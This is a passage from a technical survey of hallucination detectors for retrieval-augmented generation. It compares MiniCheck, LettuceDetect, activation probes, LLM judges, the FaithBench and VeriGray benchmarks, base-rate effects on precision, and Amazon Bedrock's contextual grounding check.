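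In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had already built detectors from the internal activity of models that did not write the answer, although Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of no earlier probe on such a model. The detectors' features include how strongly the model attends to the source document while processing the answer. Their best AUROC on held-out RAGTruth answers was 0.837. In both projects, the size of the model reading the answer made little difference. Results for Singh and colleagues' seven models, which had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, were within 2.3 percentage points of one another, and those for Rathmayr and colleagues' four observers were within 1.5 points.

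### MiniCheck: training on made-up documents

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, built an entailment classifier that checks one sentence at a time. They wanted it to catch errors that a reader finds only by combining several parts of a document. In one example, a summary says that airlines blame weather and labor problems, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labor one. Most of the summary sentence is right, and a reader has to check its parts separately to find the error.

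Few real examples of such errors come with labels, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. They split a claim into separate facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences per fact that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences. To make a document that no longer supports the claim, they left out one sentence of a pair and had GPT-4 write the document again. In a second procedure, they started from real documents and deleted sentences one by one. The two procedures produced 14,000 training examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset.

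The largest MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters. It scores each sentence against each document and keeps the highest score, so a sentence passes if any single document supports it. The model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues assembled from ten human-labeled datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost about $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

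### Results on the test split

Rathmayr and colleagues report F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for every detector.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms, on an older graphics card |
| Yes-or-no judge, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms, on a separate machine |
| LettuceDetect-base | 0.840 | 0.751 | 53 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
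| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect-large with the 3B probe | 0.915 | 0.809 | 81 ms or more |
| LettuceDetect-large with the 14B probe | 0.924 | 0.820 | 198 ms or more |

The combined score is 0.45 times LettuceDetect's score plus 0.55 times the probe's. The times for the combinations are estimates for running both detectors at once on separate graphics cards with no loss of speed. When Rathmayr and colleagues tried this, it took about a third longer than estimated.

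The best probe ranks answers better than LettuceDetect-large but has a lower F1 at the default threshold. An operator who does not want to tune a threshold might therefore prefer LettuceDetect alone, which also marks the doubtful words.

The two detectors have different strengths. Rathmayr and colleagues report that the share of unsupported answers ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across the tasks. The count for summaries is the total of 943 unsupported answers minus those from the other two tasks.

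| Task | Unsupported, of 900 answers | LettuceDetect-large, AUROC | 14B probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 160 (17.8%) | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Data-to-text | 579 (64.3%) | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Summarization | 204 (22.7%) | 0.746 | 0.838 |

LettuceDetect does best on business descriptions, where it can match words against a record. The probe's advantage is greatest on summaries, which paraphrase more. These different strengths probably explain why averaging the two helps.

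The AUROC for all 2,700 answers is also higher than the results for single tasks would suggest. Many of the pairs used to calculate it consist of an unsupported business description and a supported answer to a question. A detector can order such a pair correctly just by giving business descriptions low scores in general. MiniCheck's AUROC is 0.663 overall but between 0.490 and 0.605 on the individual tasks, so on some of them it is no better than guessing. The best combination averages 0.901 over the three tasks, which is a fairer guide for an operator whose system does only one of them.

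*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that incidental features of RAGTruth answers may be correlated with the labels. Length is one such feature, since ranking the answers by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, about the same as MiniCheck's. The probe depends little on length. Its AUROC falls only from 0.894 to 0.881 when Rathmayr and colleagues compare answers of similar length.

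### How much the leading detectors owe to their training

LettuceDetect and the probes were trained on answers from the same six generators as the test answers, to the same kinds of prompt, with labels that follow the same rules. MiniCheck was trained on none of this data. The shared rules include the one about empty fields, which matters because business descriptions make up 61% of the unsupported test answers.

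Rathmayr and colleagues also appear to have given MiniCheck whole answers, although Tang and colleagues designed it for single sentences. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) used it sentence by sentence on a sample of 600 RAGTruth answers and got an AUROC of 0.831. This is not directly comparable with Rathmayr and colleagues' 0.663, because ranking sentences is a different task from ranking answers. Still, the lower figure is probably due more to how Rathmayr and colleagues used MiniCheck than to its limits. Bouke left LettuceDetect out of the comparison because its training data included RAGTruth.

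The same caution applies to the prompted judges. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of their four observer models one yes-or-no question, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728. Probes on the same models reached 0.879 to 0.894. The researchers take this as evidence that the hidden states carry information missing from the model's verdict. That may be true, but the probes had 15,090 labeled examples and the judges had none. Rathmayr and colleagues also used a single untuned prompt, and they call the judges' figures lower bounds. Bouke's judge, also a 14-billion-parameter model, reached 0.853 when asked about one sentence at a time.

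Kovács and Recski, two of the probe paper's three writers, also built LettuceDetect, so they had an interest in showing that a combination including it works best. However, the paper describes its weak points openly, and every prediction has been released for others to check. The 0.45 weight was chosen using the test answers. With equal weights, AUROC is practically unchanged, but F1 falls from 0.820 to 0.804.

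A more serious question is how well the probes work on other datasets. Rathmayr and colleagues ran them, without further training, on HaluEval, the dataset of deliberately generated errors.

| HaluEval task | AUROC across the four probes |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837 to 0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682 to 0.804 |
| Summarization | 0.643 to 0.704 |

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the result in the second row. But it does contain summaries, and the probes still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on summaries than they did on RAGTruth. Singh and colleagues included HaluEval in their training data and reached almost 1.0 on it, so its errors are easy to detect for a detector trained on similar ones.

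The advantage is reversed on LLM-AggreFact, which Singh and colleagues' detectors were not trained on. Their balanced accuracy was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck. Singh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to cutting source documents to 1,200 characters in training, whereas the benchmark's documents average about 3,000 characters.

LettuceDetect also does poorly on new material. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) tested it on answers containing program code, in which they had planted errors such as calls to nonexistent functions. The larger version's F1 for locating unsupported text was 0.17, compared with 0.59 on RAGTruth. A new 2-billion-parameter detector that they trained partly on code reached 0.60.

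Changing the generator seems to matter less than changing the material. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one generator's answers from the training data and tested the probe on that generator, AUROC changed by about 0.02 at most. However, all six generators date from 2023 and no test input was longer than about 2,700 tokens, so these results don't show how the probes would handle a 2026 model working from dozens of long documents.

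### Strong language models as judges

In 2024, Niu and colleagues tried GPT-4-turbo as a judge. It flagged 97.9% of the unsupported answers, but its precision of 46.9% implies that it also flagged about 59% of the supported ones. On business descriptions, its recall of 100% and precision of 64.3% are possible only if it flagged all 900 answers. Its F1 for that task was still 0.78, because flagging every answer can produce a high F1 when most answers are unsupported.

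In a much more recent test, reported in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 2,675 RAGTruth answers, including all 943 unsupported ones. They also tested decision models, a new kind of model that chooses among fixed verdicts and returns a probability for each without writing text. The LettuceDetect-large row uses Kovács and Recski's figures.

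| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| jev, a decision model | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| pplx, a decision model | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 78.0% | 10.2% | 83.9% |

LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter model from early 2025, thus does about as well as gpt-6-sol, a strong general model from 2026. This is partly because LettuceDetect had learned RAGTruth's rules. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may also be real errors that the annotators overlooked, like the 100 passengers. So the table doesn't show that LettuceDetect would judge another company's answers better, and LettuceDetect's result on code suggests that it might not. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* also found that a simple prompted judge often rivaled detectors trained on labels.

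The detectors differ more in cost and speed than in accuracy. Checking the 2,675 answers cost about $11 with gpt-6-sol and 9 cents with pplx. Each check took 2.0 seconds with gpt-6-sol and 0.34 seconds with pplx. Liu and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the answers that pplx classifies with the least confidence go to another decision model. The cascade's balanced accuracy was 84.6%, but they chose the best settings using the same answers on which they measured accuracy.

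gpt-6-sol's scores leave an operator little room to reduce its 28.8% false-alarm rate by changing the threshold. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues studied, the model was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

### The same detector at three base rates

The best probe's F1 is about 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, compared with 0.763 overall. These two generators make fewer errors than the other four, with errors in 9.3% and 10.2% of their answers. Much of the drop in F1 follows from this lower base rate alone.

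Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, close to LettuceDetect-large's figures, and checks 1,000 answers.

| Base rate | Unsupported answers flagged | Supported answers flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 280 of 350 | 65 of 650 | 81% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% | 0.59 |
| 3% | 24 of 30 | 97 of 970 | 20% | 0.32 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. As unsupported answers become rarer, it has fewer errors to find and more supported answers on which to raise a false alarm. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, precision is

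b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

A base rate of 3% is realistic, since the best model on Vectara's leaderboard in November 2025 had a reported rate of 3.3%. At that rate, an operator who withheld every flagged answer would withhold 97 sound answers to stop 24 unsupported ones. If the operator added warnings instead, about four in five would be wrong, and users might learn to ignore them.

The base rate explains only part of the fall in the probe's F1, because a detector with constant recall and a constant false-alarm rate would still have scored about 0.59. The probe also ranks these answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.811 for GPT-4's and 0.824 for GPT-3.5's. Better generators may make subtler mistakes. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers are unsupported. If the probe caught 30 of them, an F1 of 0.40 would mean it also flagged about 78 supported answers.

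Detectors that looked equivalent on RAGTruth also differ in precision when the base rate of unsupported answers is low. If the recall and false-alarm rates in the comparison with gpt-6-sol carried over to other base rates, precision would be as follows.

| Detector | Precision at 35% | At 10% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 80% | 46% | 19% |
| pplx | 92% | 70% | 40% |

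Although gpt-6-sol and pplx have the same balanced accuracy, if 3% of answers were unsupported, a flag from pplx would be more than four times as likely to be right as one from gpt-6-sol. However, pplx misses nearly a third of the unsupported answers. For an operator who withholds flagged answers, a low false-alarm rate is probably more important than high recall. If a person reviews each flag, or if a missed error could injure someone, gpt-6-sol may be the better choice because of its higher recall.

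At high base rates, by contrast, the answers that pass are less trustworthy. In the 1,000-answer example, 11% of the answers that pass are unsupported at a base rate of 35%, compared with under 1% at a base rate of 3%. Niu and colleagues saw this when they used a detector to choose between two models' answers and kept only those in which it found nothing unsupported. With Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 328 of 450 prompts still had an answer, and 19.3% of those answers were unsupported, down from 52.4% when they chose at random. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 448 prompts still had an answer, and the rate fell from 9.8% to 4.8%.

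### Adjusting scores and estimating the true rate

An operator can correct calibrated RAGTruth scores for a new base rate, as in the example of Vectara's customer. For example, 20 RAGTruth answers with a support score of 0.5 would include 10 unsupported and 10 supported ones. In the test split, 349 of every 1,000 answers are unsupported. If only 100 of every 1,000 are unsupported in the operator's system, the operator multiplies the 10 unsupported answers by 100/349, which gives about 2.9, and the 10 supported ones by 900/651, which gives about 13.8. The chance that an answer with this score is unsupported is then 2.9 / (2.9 + 13.8), or about 17%, so its corrected support score is 0.83.

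For any score, the rule in terms of odds is

new odds = old odds × [b₁ / (1 − b₁)] / [b₀ / (1 − b₀)],

where the odds are those of being unsupported, b₀ is the old base rate and b₁ the new one. Here the multiplier is 0.111 / 0.536, or about 0.21. An operator who wants to flag only answers that are more likely unsupported than not would have to lower the threshold on the original scores from 0.5 to about 0.17.

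The correction assumes that the probe separates supported from unsupported answers equally well in both places. Its weaker ranking of GPT-4's answers suggests that this assumption can fail when the generator changes. The probe's calibration also varies by task. The average difference between its scores and the observed frequencies is 0.07 over the whole test split, but reaches 0.12 on one task. The corrected score is therefore a better starting point than the original, but an operator still needs to check it against some labeled answers.

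To apply the correction, an operator has to know the new base rate. The formula for a leaderboard's reported rate, b × r + (1 − b) × f, also gives the share of answers that a detector flags, q. Solving it for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f).

If a detector catches 80% of unsupported answers, wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and flags 17% of all answers, the estimated share of unsupported answers is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. The flag rate overstates this share by 7 percentage points. If the 17% comes from 1,000 answers, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

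When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A flag rate of 12.1% implies a base rate of 3% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but about 0.1% if it is 12%. If the detector flags fewer than 10% of answers, the formula gives a negative number, which usually means that the benchmark's false-alarm rate is too high for the operator's own material. Measuring that rate requires a hand-checked sample of the system's own supported answers, with several hundred needed to tell 10% from 12% with even modest confidence.

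## FaithBench: summaries on which detectors disagree

RAGTruth's test answers come from six generators and were not selected for difficulty, so they include both easy and hard cases. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* only from article summaries on which existing detectors had disagreed, and had people judge them. Of the 20 detector set-ups they tested, the best had a balanced accuracy of 62%, and 14 scored between 48% and 57%, close to guessing. Nine of the sixteen researchers worked at Vectara, whose HHEM was among the detectors that did badly.

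### Picking 75 articles out of a leaderboard

Bao and colleagues used the articles on Vectara's leaderboard, which many models had already summarized. They kept the summaries of ten generators from eight model families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They mostly chose the smallest current version in each family because people use the cheap models most.

Five detectors then checked the summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher classifiers, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. Bao and colleagues called a summary challenging if the detectors disagreed about it, and kept the 115 articles with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. They then dropped articles that contradicted themselves, contained stray captions or advertisements, or required knowledge of European sport that the annotators lacked. That left 75 articles and 750 summaries.

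The articles are short, with a median of 184 words, and some are misleading in themselves. One joins a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, to a sentence about *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o mistakenly wrote that the song appears on the album. A search component creates much the same risk when it returns two pages about different things with the same name.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled the summaries. Two or three of them read each summary, marked every doubtful span, gave it a label and explained why. They worked alone first and then discussed their disagreements.

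### Unwanted, questionable and benign

The annotators had three labels for doubtful text. A summary in which they marked nothing counted as consistent.

| Label | Meaning | The source | The summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Contradicts the source, or adds something that neither the source nor general knowledge supports | Goldfish weigh 1 pound; koi weigh up to 2 pounds | Koi weigh 1 pound |
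| Questionable | People may reasonably differ over whether it is an error | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | It was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | Not in the source, but general knowledge or common sense supports it and a reader would accept it | Names the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without saying what it is | Calls *Finding Dory* a film |

The benign label is meant to separate additions that harm the reader from those that don't, a distinction that a strict rule like RAGTruth's ignores. But the label is hard to apply. For example, one article reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere by 22 February 2020, and a summary calls them cases "of the disease". The annotators labeled this addition unwanted because the article never mentions a disease. Most readers could infer that the cases are of a disease as easily as they could tell that *Finding Dory* is a film,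 so benign seems the better label by FaithBench's definition.

How an operator treats benign additions should depend on the application. Withholding the *Finding Dory* summary would deprive a reader of a good answer and protect nobody. A tool that summarizes contracts or medical records may have to forbid even true additions, since nobody can trace them to the file. The choice also affects how generators rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place on unwanted content, which appeared in 48% of its summaries. It dropped to seventh when benign additions counted too, because a benign addition was the worst fault in another 21%.

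Bao and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label on any of its spans, then counted unwanted and questionable summaries as unsupported, and benign and consistent ones as supported. Their published rates imply 424 unwanted, 77 questionable, 74 benign and 175 consistent summaries, so 501 of the 750 (67%) count as unsupported. RAGTruth's stricter rule would also count the 74 benign summaries as unsupported, so a detector that has learned that rule is marked wrong on FaithBench when it flags them.

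### Two ways to score 52%

Bao and colleagues report each detector's balanced accuracy and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which Tamber and colleagues also use. These two figures and the label counts are enough to work out roughly how many summaries each detector flagged.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall (approximate) | False-alarm rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
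| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 62.3% | 47% | 22% |
| o1-mini as judge | 61.2% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.2% | 16% | 4% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.3% | 17% | 7% |
| MiniCheck-Roberta | 52.0% | 57% | 53% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | 9% | 5% |

These results are historical, since all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The detectors in the last two rows have the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors, as gpt-6-sol and pplx did on RAGTruth. HHEM-2.1-Open flagged about 44 of the 501 unsupported summaries, so a system that relied on it would have shown nearly all of them. MiniCheck-Roberta, a smaller version of MiniCheck, flagged more than half of all summaries. A system that withheld the summaries it flagged would have lost about half of the supported ones for little benefit.

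HHEM would have flagged more at a higher threshold, and it is not always so permissive. *HalluDetect* (2025) ran HHEM-2.1 on a legal chatbot's answers, where its recall was 98% and its precision 28%. LettuceDetect did about the same. The main source of false alarms was benign content that both detectors kept flagging, including suggestions, follow-up questions and common-sense remarks, such as that a doctor should have given the correct medicine. An operator who withheld the answers HHEM flagged would have removed many harmless ones.

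RAGAS, which checks an answer claim by claim, ranked first on whole summaries. When Bao and colleagues scored single sentences instead, its balanced accuracy fell to 50.0%, while that of the MiniCheck models rose to between 56% and 58%. RAGAS could apparently detect that something was wrong with a summary but not identify the sentence, which would make it a poor basis for highlighting. The test was a little harsh, though, because it counted any sentence that RAGAS had not explicitly checked as one it had passed.

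### What selecting for disagreement does to a score

Suppose two detectors each judge 90% of 1,000 answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on about 810 answers and both wrong on about 10. They disagree on the other 180, and since each verdict is yes or no, exactly one of them is right each time. Their average accuracy on those 180 answers must therefore be 50%, however accurate they are on the rest.

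FaithBench used five detectors and selected whole articles, so its selection still pulls accuracy towards 50%, but less strongly than in this example. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 85.1% on RAGTruth summaries to 62.5% on FaithBench with the same prompt. The FaithBench figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o misjudges ordinary answers.

Selection can't fully explain the low scores, because MiniCheck and o1-mini also did poorly and neither was used to choose the articles. The summaries themselves seem to be hard to judge.

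Summaries on which detectors disagree may matter most to an operator, because readers can often spot blatant errors themselves but have only the detector to protect them from subtle ones. For example, one FaithBench article says that the actress Sheryl Lee completed the *Twin Peaks* revival in 2016 and gives 2017 as its date, while a summary says that she reprised her role in 2017. Few users would check this. If newer generators make fewer but subtler mistakes, as GPT-4's results on RAGTruth suggested, the errors a detector needs to catch will look more like those in FaithBench.

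FaithBench also contains few errors that all five detectors miss. Bao and colleagues skipped articles on which the detectors mostly agreed, reasoning that software already catches obvious errors. But detectors can agree and all be wrong, like the two in the example on 10 answers, and no combination of the five would catch those errors.

### How far the annotators agreed

A detector's score is only as meaningful as the labels used to compute it. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on the labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

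| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

With FaithBench's mix of labels, two annotators would disagree by chance on about 41% of the summaries in the first row. An alpha of 0.749 therefore means that two annotators actually disagreed on about 10% of them. The same calculation for the last row gives about 23%. Some of these disagreements were between "questionable" and "unwanted", which the final verdict merges, so annotators probably agreed on the verdict for between 77% and 90% of summaries.

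A detector that agreed with the annotators as well as they agreed with each other would score in roughly that range. So we can't expect a detector to reach 100%, and one at 85% might have little room to improve. But 62% is far below the range, and human disagreement can't explain most of the gap.

This ceiling is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, the alphas were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Independent agreement can be much higher on short factual answers, and the two annotators in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* agreed on 90.3% of 300 answers. Second, annotators can agree and still be wrong. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) re-examined FaithBench and found a summary that dates a Booker Prize shortlist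 to 2014, although the article says only that it was the prize's 46th year. Every annotator had labeled the sentence consistent.

FaithBench's labeling procedure protects it from a common fault, which is that people tend to pass a summary when most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found this tendency in four other benchmarks, which attach a single human label to each whole summary. They reviewed sentences that five judge models had all flagged inside summaries labeled faithful, and found that between 50% and 89% of them, depending on the benchmark, were unsupported. A detector can score well on such labels by being equally lenient. FaithBench's annotators had to mark individual spans, and the worst span decided the label, so their general impression of a summary had less influence.

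### FaithJudge: a judge that sees the marked errors

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FaithBench, reused its annotations in a method called FaithJudge. A judge model is given the article, the summary to be checked, and the other nine summaries of the same article with the annotators' marked spans and labels. It then classifies the new summary as consistent or not.

For the main test, they gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen, and left out summaries labelled questionable or benign. This makes the task easier than Bao and colleagues', so the fair comparison is with the same judges run without the examples.

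| Judge | Best prompt without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |

With the examples, o3-mini flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and 27 of 203 consistent ones. It split the middle categories more evenly, flagging 38 of 67 questionable summaries and 34 of 84 benign ones. In another test, which counted questionable and benign summaries as unsupported, its balanced accuracy was 77.6% with the examples and 65.2% without them.

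Part of the improvement probably comes from showing the judge errors much like the ones it has to find. Ten models summarizing the same short article are likely to make the same mistakes. If an annotator has noted that the song "Hourglass" is not on James Taylor's album, the judge only has to recognize the claim when another model makes it. As Tamber and colleagues added examples, recall rose while the false-alarm rate rose only slightly, as one would expect if the judge was learning which errors to look for in that article.

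A live RAG system can't get this help. Each user's question retrieves its own set of passages, and nobody has already written nine answers from those passages and marked the errors. Annotating them would take far longer than the user will wait. Examples from other articles could still teach a judge the labeling rules, but not which parts of a particular article are likely to cause errors. The 84% is not evidence that this more limited help would work.

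FaithJudge works when the source texts stay fixed. Tamber and colleagues use it for a leaderboard, where each new generator summarizes the same annotated articles. FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of FaithBench's ten generators differently from the human labels. Before launch, an operator could do something similar by annotating several answers to each of a hundred typical questions and using them to help choose a generator. The operator would still need another detector for the answers users receive.

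### Newer judges on the same articles

Ding and colleagues reused FaithBench's articles for a new dataset, VeriGray. They removed the shortest and the self-contradictory articles, added summaries by newer models including GPT-5, and relabeled 2,044 sentences from scratch. They replaced "benign" with a more precise category for sentences that follow from the article only with outside knowledge, and annotators had to cite a web page that supplied that knowledge. About 9% of sentences fell into this category. For example, one summary says that Jack Nicklaus won the Masters golf tournament six times, where the article mentions green jackets, which are given to the tournament's winners.

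They then left out these sentences and the ambiguous ones and tested detectors on the rest.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |

GPT-5 did far better on VeriGray than any judge did on FaithBench without examples, but VeriGray scores sentences rather than summaries and excludes the cases on which people disagree most. Ding and colleagues also used five judge models, including GPT-5, to find possible labeling errors, and annotators reviewed every label that differed from any of the five models' outputs. This could have shifted the final labels towards GPT-5's outputs. The web pages in the top row were the annotators' own references, which a live system would not have.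 Still, MiniCheck scored 60.8% on the same sentences, which suggests that much of GPT-5's lead is real.

FaithBench is still used as a reference for comparison. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) built an automatic test suite for judge models. They checked it by ranking 11 judges on faithfulness and comparing the result with a ranking based on FaithBench's human labels. The correlation was 0.852, where 1 would mean the same order.

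Ding and colleagues also tried keeping only the sentences that GPT-5, given the web pages, classified as explicitly supported, meaning that the article states every event and relation in them. This kept just over 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unsupported, compared with about 15% across the whole dataset. An operator who applied this rule would remove most of the errors, but also more than a third of the text, much of it sound.

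## Amazon Bedrock: withholding answers that score below a threshold

HHEM, LettuceDetect and MiniCheck return scores, and the operator has to write the code that acts on them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Bedrock, a service for running language models from several companies. Developers can add Guardrails, a set of checks on a model's inputs and outputs. One of these, the contextual grounding check, scores each answer against the retrieved passages and can also replace a low-scoring answer with a standard message.

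### Two scores and two thresholds

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that takes the retrieved passages, the user's question and the answer, and returns two scores. The grounding score measures how well the passages support the answer, and the relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question.

AWS illustrates the two scores with a bank's list of fees. The bank charges nothing to open a checking account or make domestic transfers, $10 a month to keep the account, 1% for international transfers and 23.99% for late credit card payments.

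| Question | Answer | Grounding | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fees on a checking account? | $10 a month and 1% on international transfers; opening the account and domestic transfers are free | High | High |
| What is the transaction charge on a credit card? | 23.99% | Low | High |
| What does it cost to use a checking account? | The late-payment charge on a credit card is 23.99% | High | Low |
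| What does it cost to use a checking account? | A brokerage account costs $0.50 per trade | Low | Low |

In the second row, the model attached a real figure to the wrong charge, much as the model in the ultrasound example merged two ranges. In the third row, the passages support the answer, but it is useless to this customer. HHEM would probably pass it, because its input doesn't include the question. AWS counts an answer that fails either test as a hallucination, so an operator who uses blocked answers to estimate how often a generator produces unsupported claims should count the two failures separately.

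The operator sets a threshold for each score, from 0 to 0.99. AWS does not allow a threshold of 1 because it would block every answer. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig* lists two actions for an answer that falls below a threshold. BLOCK replaces the answer with a message the operator wrote in advance. NONE leaves the answer unchanged and returns the result of the check in the trace, a record the operator's software can read.

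Neither BLOCK nor NONE shows the user a warning. An operator who wants one has to choose NONE and program the application to read the result from the trace and display the notice. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* instead recommends NONE for testing a guardrail without affecting customers. The operator can look for false alarms and missed errors, adjust the settings, and switch to BLOCK once the results look right.

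The check accepts up to 100,000 characters of passages, a question of up to 1,000 characters and an answer of up to 5,000. The passage limit is roughly 24,000 tokens, so the longest articles on Vectara's leaderboard would not fit. The answer limit is about 800 words, which is enough for a chat reply but not for a long report. AWS evaluates all the passages together, whereas MiniCheck compares a sentence with each document separately. Evaluating them together should make it easier to verify a supported answer that combines facts from two passages.

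### Classic and Standard tiers

AWS offers the check in two tiers. In the Classic tier, the default, anything absent from the passages lowers the grounding score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. A polite offer to help open an account could lower the score of a correct answer about fees. HHEM and LettuceDetect had a similar problem with the legal chatbot in *HalluDetect*.

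*Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, by the consultancy Caylent, describes a similar problem at a legal services firm. Caylent found that the check worked well on short, isolated questions but often gave low scores to well-grounded answers in longer conversations, even though Caylent supplied the whole chat history along with the retrieved documents. It suspects that joining many turns into one text loses the structure of the conversation. Caylent gives no figures, and it sells custom systems like the Claude-based judge it built to replace the check. Its account is therefore a reason to test the check on conversations, but not evidence of how often the check fails.

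The Standard tier allows for answers that include reasoning or conversation. AWS also reports that its scores are more consistent across answers that mean the same thing in different words. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* advises customers to consider this tier if strict grounding "blocks too many valid responses", so AWS evidently regards false alarms as a real problem with Classic. The grounding check gained its Standard tier some time after June 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced tiers for only those two checks. Caylent's complaint probably concerns Classic, because its sample code uses a Claude model from early 2024.

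For conversational and reasoning uses on the Standard tier, AWS calls 0.7 a reasonable starting point for both thresholds. The Standard and Classic tiers can score the same answer differently, so a threshold that suits one may not suit the other, and AWS tells customers to retest after switching. If an operator updates a Standard guardrail without specifying the tier in the request, Bedrock resets it to Classic. The guardrail could then start blocking sound answers even though nobody changed the threshold.

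### A blocked answer about quantum computing

In *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, Gupta (2024), an Amazon employee, described how one answer was blocked. Gupta set the grounding threshold at 0.85 and the relevance threshold at 0.5. The passage came from Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, and the question was what Amazon was doing in quantum computing.

The extract doesn't mention quantum computing, but the model answered anyway, with information about Amazon Braket, the company's quantum computing service. The answer was relevant, but its grounding score was 0.01, so Bedrock replaced it with the standard message. When Gupta then loaded the whole letter into a searchable collection and asked the same question, Bedrock blocked the answer again.

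Gupta describes this as preventing a hallucination. The flag was correct because the answer was unsupported, but the answer's main point was probably true, since Amazon Braket is a real quantum computing service. This answer belongs in the same cell of the table as the *Loper Bright* answer, which came from the model's memory.

If the answer was true, the user lost the name of a service that they could have looked up. They may also have wrongly concluded from the refusal that Amazon is doing nothing in quantum computing. Telling the user that the shareholder letter does not cover the subject would avoid this, but Bedrock's message can't name the missing subject because the operator writes one fixed text for the whole guardrail. An operator could come closer to such a message by choosing NONE and having the application write its own when the grounding score is low.

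Withholding the answer is easier to defend if the tool is meant only to report what the letter contains. An investor using it would assume that the information about Braket came from the letter, and might repeat it as something Amazon had told its shareholders. Withholding is even easier to defend in the bank example, where the customer would otherwise be told that a credit card transaction costs 23.99%.

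Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because any threshold low enough to let the Braket answer through (0.01 or less) would also let through nearly everything else. The operator could add documents about Braket to the collection, which might well support the same answer. Otherwise, the operator has to decide whether to show users answers that are true but unsupported.

### Text that users read before the check ends

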